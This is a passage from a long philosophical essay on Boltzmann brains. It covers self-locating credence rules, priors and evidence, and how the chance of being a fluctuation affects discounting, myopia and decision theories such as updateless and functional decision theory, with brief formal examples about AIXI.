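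This is a good answer to the charge of instability, but it assumes that you have priors to start from, and Elga's 2024 draft shows why that is a problem. In its example, a traveller tosses a coin to choose between two routes to Shangri-La. On arrival, people who take route A lose their memory of it and gain a false memory of route B. A traveller who remembers route B should therefore return to a credence of one half in each route, while still trusting their memory of the song they sang on the way, which nothing has altered. Elga compares this to finding out that someone is a liar. You stop accepting what they told you and take into account only that they said it.

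With Boltzmann brains, the suspect memories include almost everything you know. Elga asked what credences this method would then recommend and answered, "I have no idea, and maybe nothing". The likelihoods in the table are less of a problem than the priors, because the LargeBB hypothesis itself includes random formation. But it is hard to say how probable a small universe would seem to someone who had set aside all of science.

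### Does the spread of experiences favour a small universe?

SmallHuman wins under moderate evidence because Boltzmann brains have such a wide range of possible experiences. Page had calculated this effect in 2017. He divides all possible observations into N_O orderly ones, which ordinary observers can have, and N_D disorderly ones, which only Boltzmann brains have. In a theory without Boltzmann brains, ordinary observers make each orderly observation n times, so any particular one has a probability of 1/N_O. A rival theory has the same ordinary observers, plus Boltzmann brains that make every possible observation p times. The probability of a particular orderly observation is then (n + p)/[(n + p)N_O + pN_D]. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which an orderly observation favours the theory without Boltzmann brains:

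1 + pN_D/[(n + p)N_O]

If there are 1,000 orderly observations and a billion disorderly ones, with n = 1 and p = 1,000, the factor is about 999,000. Adding more brains can't raise it above 1,000,001, so a theory with Boltzmann brains could still end up more probable if its prior were more than about a million times higher. Page expects the real ratio of disorderly to orderly observations to be so large that no reasonable difference in simplicity could make up for it.

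Dogramaci and Schoenfield used the same spread of experiences to argue only that you are not a Boltzmann brain. Page's argument is about the universe itself, so it depends heavily on how self-locating evidence bears on theories. Both Page's calculation and Elga's model assume something like self-sampling among all observers. Maggiani points out that other rules remove or reverse the effect. The results for the example with n = 1 and p = 1,000 are as follows.

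| Rule | Effect of one orderly observation |
|---|---|
| Self-sampling among all observers | 999,000 to 1 against Boltzmann brains |
| Carroll's rule, which considers only observers with your data | None |
| Weighting each theory by its number of observers with your evidence | 1,001 to 1 in favour of Boltzmann brains |

In the last row, the advantage grows without limit as p increases. Maggiani also discusses compartmentalized conditionalization, a rule under which a theory keeps its full prior as long as it contains at least one observer with your evidence. A large enough universe always contains one, while a small universe often doesn't, so this rule also favours Boltzmann brains. Under either this rule or the one in the last row, a medieval peasant who noticed the exact shape of a cloud would have had extremely strong evidence for Boltzmann brains. Maggiani sets both rules aside because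 their sceptical consequences have little to do with cosmology. That is reasonable in a paper about cosmology, but it means that the spread of experiences is reassuring only to people who already accept something like self-sampling.

One difficulty with self-sampling is that it leads to the Doomsday Argument, according to which humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be unusually early humans. Another is that it penalizes a theory for containing observers unlike us, which Hartle and Srednicki objected to in the case of the Jovians. Page's disorderly brains play the same role as the Jovians, and they matter only if they count as observers we could have been. If brains full of noise aren't conscious, N_D could be much smaller. With equal numbers of orderly and disorderly observations, the factor could never exceed 2.

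This is also why Carroll can't simply adopt Page's solution. Carroll's rule leaves out the disorderly observers, so he needs another reason to reject universe B.

### How far can the evidence support such a theory?

In *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, Wallace (2022) argues that the apparent evidence for theories dominated by Boltzmann brains doesn't support them. In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard explains that Wallace distinguishes primary evidence, such as experimental results, from proximal evidence, such as the journal articles and memories through which we know those results. Wallace assumes that, given the articles and memories, the results are very unlikely to have differed substantially from what those sources report.

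This assumption limits how credible universe B can be. If you are 99 per cent sure that your articles and memories reflect real results, you have only 1 per cent left for the possibility that they don't. Under the indifference principle, you would almost certainly be a fluctuation in universe B, so almost all your credence in B has to fit into that 1 per cent. Your credence in B therefore can't be much more than 0.01, whatever the data show. Someone who accepts indifference can't combine a credence of 0.225 in universe B with 99 per cent confidence in their records. They must reduce the first to about 0.01 or the second to about 0.775.

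Carroll is therefore right that a theory like this can't gain much support from evidence that its believers would have to distrust. But this limit on its support follows from ordinary probability theory, applies only to people who accept indifference, and doesn't require giving the theory a prior of zero.

Pittard argues against Wallace that giving sceptical scenarios a low prior doesn't guarantee that they stay improbable after you see the evidence. Suppose the prior chance that you would have these memories and they would be accurate was one in a trillion, while the chance that you would have them and they would be misleading was nine in a trillion. Both are tiny, but once you have the memories, there is a 90 per cent chance that they mislead you. To rule this out, Wallace would have to assume that no evidence could ever overcome our initial trust in our records, which Pittard finds implausible.

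### A threat that doesn't require being a Boltzmann brain

Pittard agrees that you can't reasonably conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. Your only reason for thinking so would be the reports of human scientists, which a Boltzmann brain knows nothing about. But Pittard thinks most philosophers have stopped there and missed a more serious threat.

Suppose you seem to have read many reliable reports that cosmologists agree on a model in which Boltzmann brains dominate. Then either Boltzmann brains do dominate, or cosmologists agree that they do but are wrong, or there is no such agreement and something has badly misled you. Under indifference, you can't accept that Boltzmann brains dominate and keep trusting your memory. If the reports are an illusion, perhaps because of a very realistic dream or a vast conspiracy, you can't trust much else either. You can keep your ordinary confidence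 only by believing that the cosmologists are wrong, which gets harder as the evidence for their model gets stronger.

Pittard compares this to flipping 100 coins that all land tails. You collect the coins from shop change, sofa cushions and public fountains, then walk into the woods alone and flip each one once. If the coins are fair, the chance of getting all tails is 1 in 2^100, or about 10^−30. You would normally dismiss the idea that you are dreaming or that someone has tampered with your memory, but after 100 tails it may be more credible than luck.

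The current evidence for Boltzmann brains is nowhere near that strong. Pittard concedes that cosmology is unsettled and that it would not be very surprising if the leading models were wrong. The threat would become serious only if the evidence grew much stronger, perhaps as strong as the evidence that other galaxies exist. Even then, some people could reject a philosophical assumption instead of distrusting their own memory. They might decide that consciousness depends on more than the brain, or that a God who dislikes mass deception will end the universe in time to prevent it.

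Because this threat depends on indifference, Pittard defends the principle against Dogramaci and Schoenfield's proof that it has absurd consequences. Their proof assumes that even if you are a Boltzmann brain, it is unlikely that most brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Pittard replies that Boltzmann brains can be very likely to make up most of the brains with your evidence even if they are rare overall. Suppose a machine samples 1,000 brains with orderly experiences and displays how many are Boltzmann brains, and you see the number 1,000. If only one such brain in 1,001 is a Boltzmann brain, a reliable observer would see this number less than once in 10^3000 tries. A Boltzmann brain only imagines the display, so it is as likely to see 1,000 as any other number from 0 to 1,000. Boltzmann brains therefore outnumber ordinary observers by about 10^2994 to one among those who see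 1,000. This answers an objection to indifference without giving a reason to accept it.

### Trusting the standard model within limits

Maggiani suggests that cosmologists could be wrong about Boltzmann brains simply because the standard model of cosmology, with its constant dark energy, is an effective theory, meaning one that is reliable only within a certain range. Equations that describe a solid as continuous, for example, work well at large scales but give infinite answers at very small ones, so physicists stop using them at about the size of an atom, or 0.1 nanometres. Many philosophers and physicists view quantum field theory the same way and expect a deeper theory to replace it at very short distances.

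Maggiani gives three reasons to treat the cosmological model similarly. First, if we extend the model far enough into the future, it undermines the evidence for it. Second, the times involved, roughly exp(10^66) years or more for a single brain, are far beyond anything we can test. Third, the problem never arises in some possible deeper theories. Besides theories with vacuum decay or fading dark energy, these include ones in which dark energy grows denser until it tears apart galaxies, atoms and finally space itself in a "Big Rip".

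On this view, astronomical data can strongly confirm the model for the times we can study without confirming that it holds forever. Your credence that it holds forever should never rise much above its prior, which was low because the claim is so specific. Maggiani doesn't treat instability as a reason for a low prior, so Kotzen's objection doesn't apply. The view also has no rule that would make Elga's sensors prevent a war.

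The comparison with quantum field theory is only partly convincing. That theory gives infinite answers at short distances, whereas the equations of the cosmological model still work trillions of years from now. Only our justification for believing them breaks down, and this doesn't show that the universe will behave differently. Treating the model as effective is a good reason not to be sure of universe B, but the credence of 0.225 already allows for that uncertainty. Maggiani accepts that even if each theory with Boltzmann brains is improbable, all of them together might not be. To be confident that we don't live in such a universe, we would still need to assume from the start that we probably don't, and Maggiani leaves the justification of that assumption to traditional work on scepticism.

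The proposal also can't help if the evidence for Boltzmann brains comes from nearby, as in Pittard's example of the machine that samples brains. Maggiani repeats a story that Elga attributes to the philosopher Hartry Field. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats and notices that the program stimulating them is titled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He has good reason to worry, and limiting our theories of the distant future wouldn't change that.

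### Giving up the external world

A more radical answer is algorithmic idealism, the view that an observer is a pattern with no location in any world. *Realism about the external world* (July 2026) is an adversarial collaboration, a paper that opponents write together to find out exactly where they disagree. In it, Markus Müller defends algorithmic idealism and argues that physical worlds emerge from such patterns, while Kelvin McQueen argues against the view.

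In Müller's theory, it makes no sense to ask whether you are a Boltzmann brain, but you can still ask what you will experience next. The theory assigns higher probability to experiences that follow from your present state by a simple rule. Ordinary life continuing is much simpler in this sense than a sudden burst of chaos, so it predicts that ordinary life will continue, however many Boltzmann brains there are. If this is right, cosmologists can't reject a model for predicting too many Boltzmann brains.

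McQueen objects that your pattern may include more than you are aware of. In one of Müller's examples, an insect is about to walk off a table, and its nervous system registers the edge even if the insect doesn't notice it. A Boltzmann brain's outer layers might likewise register the chaos around it, so dissolving would be the predictable next step. Müller replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains form with practically no correlation between their contents and their surroundings, so their next experiences are random noise that no simple rule can predict.

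This reply works for typical Boltzmann brains, but both authors agree that the theory still needs to explain how people should predict their future when they have access to only part of their own pattern. Müller also accepts that the meaning of the theory's probabilities needs clarifying. These probabilities describe what each person will privately experience next, and in general no experiment that other people could repeat would test them.

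## Would an agent that took the hypothesis seriously plan only for the next moment?

Stuart Armstrong, in the blog post *Anthropics made easy?*, argues that the possibility that you are a Boltzmann brain should make no difference to what you decide. Your choice has consequences only if you survive the next microsecond, so you should choose as if you will. He treats the possibility that induction stops working tomorrow the same way, because you would have no idea how to prepare for it.

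A reader replied by comparing an hour of lifting weights, which benefits you later, with an hour of eating chocolate, which you enjoy at once. The reader asked why you wouldn't eat the chocolate if you expected to survive the hour and dissolve immediately afterwards. Another reader argued for the weights because surviving for longer than a microsecond is extremely strong evidence that you are not a Boltzmann brain, so anyone who really has an hour to fill should plan as an ordinary person would. The response was that in a universe at maximum entropy, a person who lasts an hour by chance is still more likely than a person on Earth.

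The harshest reply concerned Neal's rule, under which you take into account only that someone with your memories exists. This reader argued that the rule makes you extremely confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. On this reader's account, you then discount distant times and places so steeply that you live in the moment and care only about yourself, even if you could press a button that would save 10^40 happy lives by colonizing space. Armstrong later marked this part of the post as obsolete and added that questions about decisions "cannot be avoided".

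### When the early reward wins

The following illustrative model does not come from the literature. You can choose either an early reward worth r or a late one worth R. Your credence is p that you are a fluctuation observer and 1 − p that you are an ordinary observer who will live to collect whichever reward you choose.

Suppose a fluctuation would live long enough to collect the early reward but not the late one. The early reward is then worth r to you, and the late one is worth (1 − p)R. The early reward is better if

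p > 1 − r/R

If the chocolate is worth 1 and the weights are worth 10, you should eat the chocolate only if p is above 0.9.

If a fluctuation would dissolve before either reward arrived, the early reward would be worth (1 − p)r and the late one (1 − p)R. The weights are then the better choice for any p below 1, so Armstrong's argument is correct in this case. The ranking also stays the same if a fluctuation would last long enough to collect both rewards. It can change only if a fluctuation would collect the early reward but dissolve before the late one.

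More generally, let q be the probability that you will live to collect the late reward, given that you live to collect the early one. The early reward is better if q is less than r/R. Armstrong is right to leave out everyone who dies too soon for the choice to matter, but some of the others may still die before the weights benefit them.

If the chocolate's pleasure is spread evenly over the hour, a fluctuation that lasts one second enjoys only 1/3,600 of it. The chocolate is then worth p/3,600 + (1 − p), against 10(1 − p) for the weights, so it is the better choice only if p is above about 0.99997. A high credence in being a very short-lived fluctuation is therefore a weaker reason to eat the chocolate than the same credence in being one that lasts an hour.

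### One drop, or a new one every moment

An agent's survival weight for a later time is the probability it assigns to still existing then, in a world it can affect. In this model, the survival weight starts at 1, falls to 1 − p when the fluctuations dissolve, and then stays level. Ordinary discounting reduces a reward's value more with each year of delay, but here a reward in an hour and a reward in thirty years lose the same share of their value. If p, the agent's credence that it is a fluctuation, is 0.01, each of these rewards loses 1 per cent of its value, which would hardly change long-term plans such as saving for retirement.

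Economists use the same form of discounting to describe people who favour the present. Their beta-delta model multiplies every future reward by a factor β, and by a further factor δ for each period of delay. The fluctuation model has β = 1 − p and δ = 1.

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy 2005) discusses a choice between 100 dollars today and 110 dollars in a year. With Carroll's rule and the credence of 0.225 in universe B, p is also 0.225. The later sum is therefore multiplied by 0.775, which makes it worth about 85 dollars, and the agent takes the 100. If the choice is between 100 dollars in ten years and 110 dollars in eleven, the same factor applies to both sums, and the agent plans to wait for the 110.

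The agent will still want to wait when the ten years are up if it trusts its memory of them. It then knows that it wasn't a fluctuation about to dissolve, so it sets p to 0. Halevy proved more generally that an agent that updates on its own survival by Bayes's theorem, and has a constant rate of pure time preference, never has a reason to abandon its original plan, whatever pattern its risk of death follows.

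Survival can even make such an agent more patient. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* describes a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen, while crows might strip the bush at any moment. It also discusses a model by Peter Sozou in which the decision maker doesn't know how large the risk is. In that model, the longer the crows stay away, the less often the bird should expect them, and the more willing it should be to wait.

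Carroll's worried scientist, who distrusts all memories of surviving, cannot reason this way, so p returns to 0.225 at every moment. Ten years on, the agent again values the 110 dollars at about 85 and takes the 100, against its earlier plan. Rasmusen (2008) argues in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* that reversals like this come from measuring time from "now" instead of from a fixed date, not from the shape of the discount function. Long-term plans fail because the drop in survival weight moves forward every time the agent chooses, whereas a single drop would not disrupt them.

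Even a small p can badly distort an agent's planning if it persists. Suppose, for simplicity, that a fluctuation lasts a day. An agent with p = 0.01 has to do an unpleasant task once. The task takes 100 units of effort today and half a unit more for each day of delay. Doing it tomorrow would take 100.5 units, but the agent multiplies this by 0.99 and gets about 99.5, so it waits.

An agent that trusts its memory sets p to 0 the next morning and does the task, having lost half a unit by waiting. An agent that distrusts its memory compares 100.5 today with 0.99 × 101 = 99.99 tomorrow, so it waits again. After 200 days the task requires 200 units, and waiting still looks slightly better. If fluctuations last a second, each delay spares the agent only a second of effort, but it faces the same choice again a second later.

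*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies this pattern in people. Those who don't foresee their own future lack of self-control procrastinate over tasks with immediate costs, and even a small bias towards the present can harm them severely. Foreseeing it reduces procrastination but makes people more inclined to take immediate rewards too early.

An agent that understood its own pattern of discounting would also want to restrict its future choices. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* shows that people who discount this way have a motive to do so, for example by putting money into assets that are slow to sell. In the dollar example, the agent would pay up to 7.75 dollars today to make sure that it waits for the 110. It would accept the restriction because, viewed from today, both sums come after the fluctuations dissolve.

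Some agents would never reset p. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, learns by weighing every computable environment. Its probabilities for what it will observe next can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that this estimate shrinks towards zero along the path the agent actually takes, even in a dangerous environment, because AIXI can never observe its own death and so counts each survival as evidence of safety.

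AIXI therefore errs in the opposite direction from the worried scientist. It treats its whole history of observations as given, so a long history makes it confident about the future. It may still believe that actions it hasn't taken would kill it. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

### How long would a fluctuation last?

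The possibility of being a fluctuation can make an agent plan only for the next moment only if the fluctuation would last long enough for a choice to have an effect. Armstrong has estimated durations for two kinds of Boltzmann brain. One is a quantum fluctuation of the vacuum, which disappears and leaves no trace. The other consists of ordinary matter that the heat of de Sitter space has assembled.

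For a vacuum fluctuation with a mass of M kilograms that lasts t seconds, Armstrong gives a probability of about

exp(−tM × 10^51)

A one-kilogram brain needs at least a tenth of a second to have a coherent thought. Because the brain's duration appears in the exponent of the formula for its probability, one brain that lasts two seconds is exactly as likely as two unrelated brains that last one second each. Armstrong infers that a long-lived brain is just a string of separate moments that happen to fit together, though this may rest on a misreading of the physics.

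If the inference is right, a choice made in one moment has no effect on the next, so the brain can't even choose to enjoy some chocolate. A commenter on *Forcing Anthropics*, another blog post about Boltzmann brains, concludes that rationality is wasted on such brains: "Optimize for the signal, not for the noise." Physicists disagree about whether to worry about these brains at all. In *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, Davenport and Olum (2010) examine whether such brains can arise there, and consider vacuum brains an even worse problem than other kinds.

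For brains made of lasting matter, Armstrong's estimate is exp(−M × 10^69). For a human brain, this agrees with the figure from Carroll's formula. The estimate doesn't depend on time, because the matter stays in existence once it has formed. But an unprotected brain in empty space would stop working after about a second, so lasting longer requires extra equipment. On the longest moonwalk, a spacesuit kept an Apollo 17 astronaut alive for 27,416 seconds. The suit weighed about 82 kilograms, so the astronaut and suit together weighed less than 200 kilograms.

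Two hundred kilograms is far less than the total mass of 27,416 separate one-kilogram brains. Armstrong at first concluded that most Boltzmann brain experiences belong to long-lived individuals. Better equipment would strengthen this argument. Half a gram of matter and half a gram of antimatter contain enough energy to run a 20-watt brain for 140,000 years, so the longest-lived fluctuations might be computers that simulate people.

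A reader found the mistake. If one small region contains 27,416 seconds of experience, a single astronaut is a more likely source than a crowd of separate brains. But almost no region of a vast universe contains that much experience. Each extra kilogram makes a fluctuation rarer by a factor of exp(10^69), so that kilogram would have to lengthen the brain's life by about exp(10^69) seconds to compensate.

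The reader compared this to a lottery with one prize of a million pounds and a thousand prizes of 100,000. If a few of your friends have won at least a million between them, one of them probably won the million-pound prize. But a randomly chosen pound of prize money probably went to someone who won a smaller prize. By the same reasoning, most of the experiences belong to short-lived brains, and Armstrong accepted this correction.

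How short the agent's planning horizon should be is less certain. A fluctuation at equilibrium typically falls apart the way it formed, in reverse. So if cold matter is much more likely to assemble bit by bit than all at once, the most common thinker might be a slow, cold computing device that lasts far longer than a second. This would delay the drop in survival weight without removing it, and more of the fluctuations would last long enough to finish something brief, such as eating chocolate.

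### Which rules lead to myopia?

The choice of rule for self-locating credence matters much more than these details. The table below combines Armstrong's masses with the credences for universes A and B. It assumes that an observer must be a person in a spacesuit to survive another hour, and must have a habitat of about 1,000 tonnes to survive fifty years. It leaves out ordinary causes of death.

| Rules | Survival weight in an hour | Survival weight in fifty years |
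|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among all intelligent observers | About 1 | About 1 |
| All the weight on ordinary observers | 1 | 1 |
| Indifference, for someone 99 per cent sure of their records | About 0.99 | About 0.99 |
| Indifference as Carroll uses it, with a credence of 0.225 in universe B | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Neal's own rule plus indifference | About 10^(−3 × 10^10) | About 10^(−3 × 10^10) |
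| Self-sampling plus self-indication | About exp(−10^71) | About exp(−10^75) |

The survival weight of 0.99 comes from Wallace's limit on how credible universe B can be. At that weight, a late reward has to be only about 1 per cent larger than an immediate one to be worth waiting for. At Carroll's 0.775, it has to be about 29 per cent larger. In either case, an agent would still lift weights, save money and plan decades ahead, though it would also be prone to procrastinate if it distrusted its memories.

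Under these two rules, the size of the drop doesn't depend on how many larger fluctuations there are. Nearly all the fluctuations in universe B dissolve almost at once, and those that last an hour have a combined weight of about exp(−10^71), which is negligible compared with the 0.775 that remains on ordinary life in universe A. So an agent that uses Carroll's rule and assumes it will survive the next few seconds should expect to be ordinary. Armstrong's advice and the reader's defence of the weights both work very well here.

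With self-sampling plus self-indication, the same advice fails. Universe B has so many observers with your evidence that ordinary observers get a weight of only about exp(−10^122). Extremely few observers last an hour, and nearly all who do are fluctuations that will disappear soon afterwards. However long you assume you will survive, you should expect to last hardly any longer than that. An agent that followed these rules would take the nearest reward its choice could affect, because no realistic later reward is exp(10^71) times larger.

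Neal's own rule falls between these cases. It leaves universe A with a credence of about 10^(−3 × 10^10), which is still much larger than exp(−10^71). An agent would therefore give up almost anything for a pleasant next second. But it would rank two later rewards as an ordinary person would, since the only realistic way to collect either is to be ordinary. It would discount extremely at every distance only if universe A were ruled out from the start, in which case Neal's rule gives the same result as the bottom row of the table.

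The agent might still never act on its sensible ranking of later rewards. If it applied Neal's rule again at each moment, it would treat each new second as the only one that mattered and put off the weights forever.

The algorithmic idealism that Müller defends in *Realism about the external world* predicts that ordinary life will continue however many Boltzmann brains there are. An agent that accepted this view would not need the table and would plan as usual.

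### Goals about the world

So far, the agent has wanted things that it must be alive to enjoy, but many goals are not like that. A parent may want a child to do well after the parent's death, and an AI system might aim to prevent a disease whether or not it is still running when the disease disappears.

Armstrong has proposed a formula that separates the two. Let P_B be the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain at this moment. For an act a, let U(a) be how much it advances your goals in the world, and H(a) how much happiness it brings you. U_B(a) and H_B(a) are the same quantities if a Boltzmann brain with your evidence performs the act. An agent that counts only what its own act causes should choose the act with the highest value of

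P_B[U_B(a) + H_B(a)] + (1 − P_B)[U(a) + H(a)]

A brain that lasts ten seconds or less has almost no effect on the world, so Armstrong drops U_B(a):

P_B H_B(a) + (1 − P_B)[U(a) + H(a)]

If the agent doesn't care about its own happiness at all, only (1 − P_B)U(a) is left. The factor 1 − P_B is the same for every act, so the agent ranks its options exactly as it would if it had never heard of Boltzmann brains. This is true for any P_B below 1, so the agent could be almost certain that it was about to dissolve and still choose to work on curing the disease.

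An agent with both kinds of goal has to trade them off. Suppose resting brings one unit of happiness within seconds, while working brings no happiness but does a million units of good in the world. Resting is better only if P_B is above 0.999999. At Carroll's 0.225 the agent should work, and under the last two rows of the table it should rest. (Armstrong also has a version of the formula for altruists who count every brain that decides as they do, and there the happiness of Boltzmann brains can outweigh everything else.)

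Larger fluctuations complicate this, because an agent inside one has a small world it can affect. Someone in a fluctuated room could comfort a companion there but could not help anyone outside it. Even an agent indifferent to its own happiness would then have to compare nearby benefits with distant ones. For an agent who can help anyone at all, q becomes the probability that the distant people exist too.

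Under Carroll's rule, q is close to 1, because nearly all the credence that you have a companion comes from ordinary life. Under self-sampling plus self-indication, q is practically 0. In that case the button that is supposed to save 10^40 lives is almost certainly connected to nothing, and 10^40 times exp(−10^71) is still practically zero. The agent would help whoever was in the room, so it would not be selfish, but it would care only about what was close by.

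Hanson (2001) gives similar advice in *How To Live In A Simulation*, but for a different reason. If our descendants create many simulations of people like us, we may be in one, and few simulations would run for the whole of history. Hanson describes a simulated party that lasts one night. A guest who knew this would have less reason to save for retirement, because they would never retire, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation doesn't include Ethiopia. Decisions should be based on a weighted average over the worlds you might live in, so even a modest chance of being simulated is a reason to "live more for today".

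Unlike a bare Boltzmann brain, which can't delay its end, a simulated guest may be able to prolong the party. Hanson suggests being entertaining and keeping the famous guests happy. Simulations could also last long enough for their inhabitants to finish quite a few projects, so the early rewards in a simulation may include finished projects as well as brief pleasures like eating chocolate.

How bad it is to dissolve also matters only if the agent can affect its own survival. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI behaves as if death were worth 0. It therefore avoids death if its rewards range from 0 to 1, since death is then the worst outcome, but if they range from −1 to 0, death is the best outcome and an agent that knows its environment will seek it.

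*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which, at each step, a safe action earns 1 and a risky one earns 2, but the risky action has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the safe action's reward to −2 and the risky one's to −1. Always playing safe is then worth −2 and always taking the risk −1/3, so the agent chooses the risk.

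Subtracting a constant from every reward has no such effect on the choice between chocolate and weights. The agent's survival doesn't depend on what it chooses, so the subtraction changes the value of both options by the same amount. It would matter to a fluctuated astronaut who could make the oxygen last longer. Wyeth and Hutter also question whether AIXI's missing probability should count as death. They suggest that it could instead represent ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of dying.

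A comment under *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann brains*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases the decision on a preference instead of probabilities. The commenter sees no objective answer to which of their copies exist more, but cares more about copies in places that are simple to describe. They therefore carry on cooking dinner, which helps those copies, rather than meditating on mortality, which helps only the copies that are about to die. This reasoning is consistent, but it persuades only people who already have that preference, and somebody who cared about all copies equally would have no reason to cook.

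### The case for living in the moment

Other people accept the myopic conclusion and recommend it. Their position, which they call momentism, assumes that you are a Boltzmann brain and will almost certainly disintegrate at once. On this view, you have an extremely small chance of influencing your next moment of experience, and an exponentially smaller chance for each moment after that. Momentists conclude that you should concentrate on the next moment you can influence. Since there is no time to achieve anything, they say the best you can do is relax and enjoy it, and keep doing so for as long as you exist.

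The argument is cognitively unstable, because a Boltzmann brain has no reason to believe the physics behind it. Momentists concede this, but they say a proper answer would require working out from first principles what kind of universe is likely to contain you, and a Boltzmann brain doesn't have time for that. If the argument seems even slightly more convincing to you than an argument for the opposite conclusion, enjoying the moment has a positive expected value.

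Momentism is hard to fault as advice to someone who really is a Boltzmann brain, because nothing else such a brain could do would turn out better. But the advice is explicitly conditional on being one, and it doesn't address how likely that is. The excuse about lack of time also applies only to Boltzmann brains. An ordinary reader has time to check the physics, and trying to check it loses nothing if the reader would otherwise have dissolved.

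An ordinary person who follows the advice once gives up a second or two of work for a moment of calm, which is worthwhile at almost any p. If they follow it at every moment, they never lift the weights, for the same reason that the agent with p = 0.01 never does its task. Momentists also claim that the choice matters beyond its causal effects, because when you decide to enjoy the moment, you may in effect be deciding for infinitely many Boltzmann brains in the same state of mind, and so creating infinite happiness.

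## Does choosing policies instead of single acts restore long-term planning?

The momentist idea that one decision can settle what countless brains do comes from a family of decision theories. Under these theories, an agent should choose a policy, a rule that everyone who decides the same way from the same evidence will follow. The theories can also support long-term planning, because some of those who follow the policy may be ordinary observers with decades ahead of them.

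### Deciding for everyone at once

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent gives each possible world a weight that it keeps fixed whatever it observes. The agent considers everyone in every world who faces the same choice with the same information. It multiplies the value of a policy's results in each world by that world's weight, adds these up, and picks the policy with the highest total. Similarly, an agent using functional decision theory chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure runs. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) applies the same approach to agents who don't know which copy they are.

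None of these theories requires the agent to settle first whether it is a Boltzmann brain. Dai has said that an AI using the updateless theory would never conclude that it is or isn't one, because it is always both. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, also recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once.

An example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows why an agent might want to choose policies instead of single acts. A coin flip determines whether 18 copies of you wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones, or the reverse. You wake in a green room, so your credence that most rooms are green rises to 90 per cent. Everyone in a green room must say whether to give 1 dollar to each copy in a green room and take 3 dollars from each copy in a red one. You care about all the copies equally, and you know the others in green rooms will answer as you do.

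Saying yes gains 12 dollars overall if most rooms are green and loses 52 if most are red. With a 90 per cent probability that most are green, the expected gain is 5.60 dollars, so you say yes. But before the coin flip, a policy of saying yes had an expected loss of 20 dollars, so you would have wanted to commit to saying no. An updateless agent says no without needing to commit beforehand.

The 90 per cent credence may be correct. A reader pointed out that the same conflict arises when twenty ordinary people draw marbles from a bucket, and there 90 per cent is plainly right for someone who draws green. Nick Bostrom suggested that each person should take only a share of the responsibility for the group's answer. With 18 people in green rooms, your share of the 12-dollar gain is 67 cents, and with two, your share of the 52-dollar loss is 26 dollars. The expected result is then a loss of 2 dollars,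 so you say no and keep the 90 per cent credence.

Armstrong shows that the best policy also depends on what the agent values. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman goes to sleep on Sunday, then wakes once if a fair coin lands heads or twice if it lands tails. If she wakes twice, a drug erases her memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can pay x pounds for a coupon that pays 1 pound if the coin landed tails.

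If all her winnings go to a single cause, tails counts double because she buys two coupons. Her expected profit is 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to two-thirds of a pound. If she cares about the average winnings per waking, her expected profit is ½ − x, so she should pay up to half a pound. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in tails should be 2/3 or 1/2, but Armstrong derives both prices without choosing a credence.

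### Chocolate or weights for every copy

The choice between eating chocolate and lifting weights works in the same way. In an illustrative model, universe A contains one ordinary copy of you. Universe B contains one ordinary copy and N fluctuations, each of which lasts just long enough to enjoy the chocolate. Universe A has a weight of 0.775 and universe B has a weight of 0.225. Eating the chocolate is worth 1 and lifting weights is worth 10, but only an ordinary copy lives long enough to benefit from the exercise. For an agent with goals about the wider world, the values 1 and 10 can represent the good that a quick project and a long one would do there.

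| What the agent values | Score for the early reward | Score for the late reward |
|---|---|---|
| Results in the wider world | 1 | 10 |
| Average happiness of all copies | 1 | About 7.75 if N is large |
| Total happiness of all copies | 1 + 0.225N | 10 |

In the top row, the fluctuations add nothing to either score because their actions don't affect the wider world. The long project scores ten times as high as the other, even if N is exp(10^122) and universe B is certain. An agent that counted only what its own act causes would rank the two projects the same way.

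Choosing a policy also stops this agent from putting off its work one moment at a time. If its policy is always to wait another moment, its ordinary copies never start, so a policy of starting now is clearly better.

The middle row gives the same result as Carroll's rule for self-locating credence, so the agent still lifts the weights.

In the bottom row, the chocolate is the better choice once N exceeds 40, and universe B contains far more fluctuations than that. Reducing the weight of universe B to one in a billion only raises the threshold to about nine billion. An agent that values total happiness is therefore about as myopic as one that combines self-sampling with self-indication, although it never estimates the probability that it is a fluctuation.

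Armstrong finds the same pattern in the Presumptuous Philosopher case. A philosopher who wants the greatest total benefit should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if it exists, a trillion trillion copies of the philosopher win the same bet. Tomasik similarly advises acting as if the multiverse is huge, because your copies can do more good there. For someone who wants to maximize the happiness of their copies, this means acting as if universe B is real and eating the chocolate.

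A selfish agent's choice could depend on what it counts as itself. Armstrong distinguishes between caring only about your own body and caring about whoever is psychologically you. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an agent that is selfish in the first sense makes the same bets as one that values the total, and an agent that is selfish in the second sense makes the same bets as one that values the average. By the same reasoning, the first agent would eat the chocolate and the second would lift the weights.

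### Can you make other brains happy?

Armstrong has also written a formula for this problem, in the blog post *Boltzmann brain decision theory*. It is for an agent that uses functional decision theory and wants as much happiness as possible for everyone. The value of an act a is

U(a) + H(a) + Σ P(b)[U(a_b) + H_b(a_b)]

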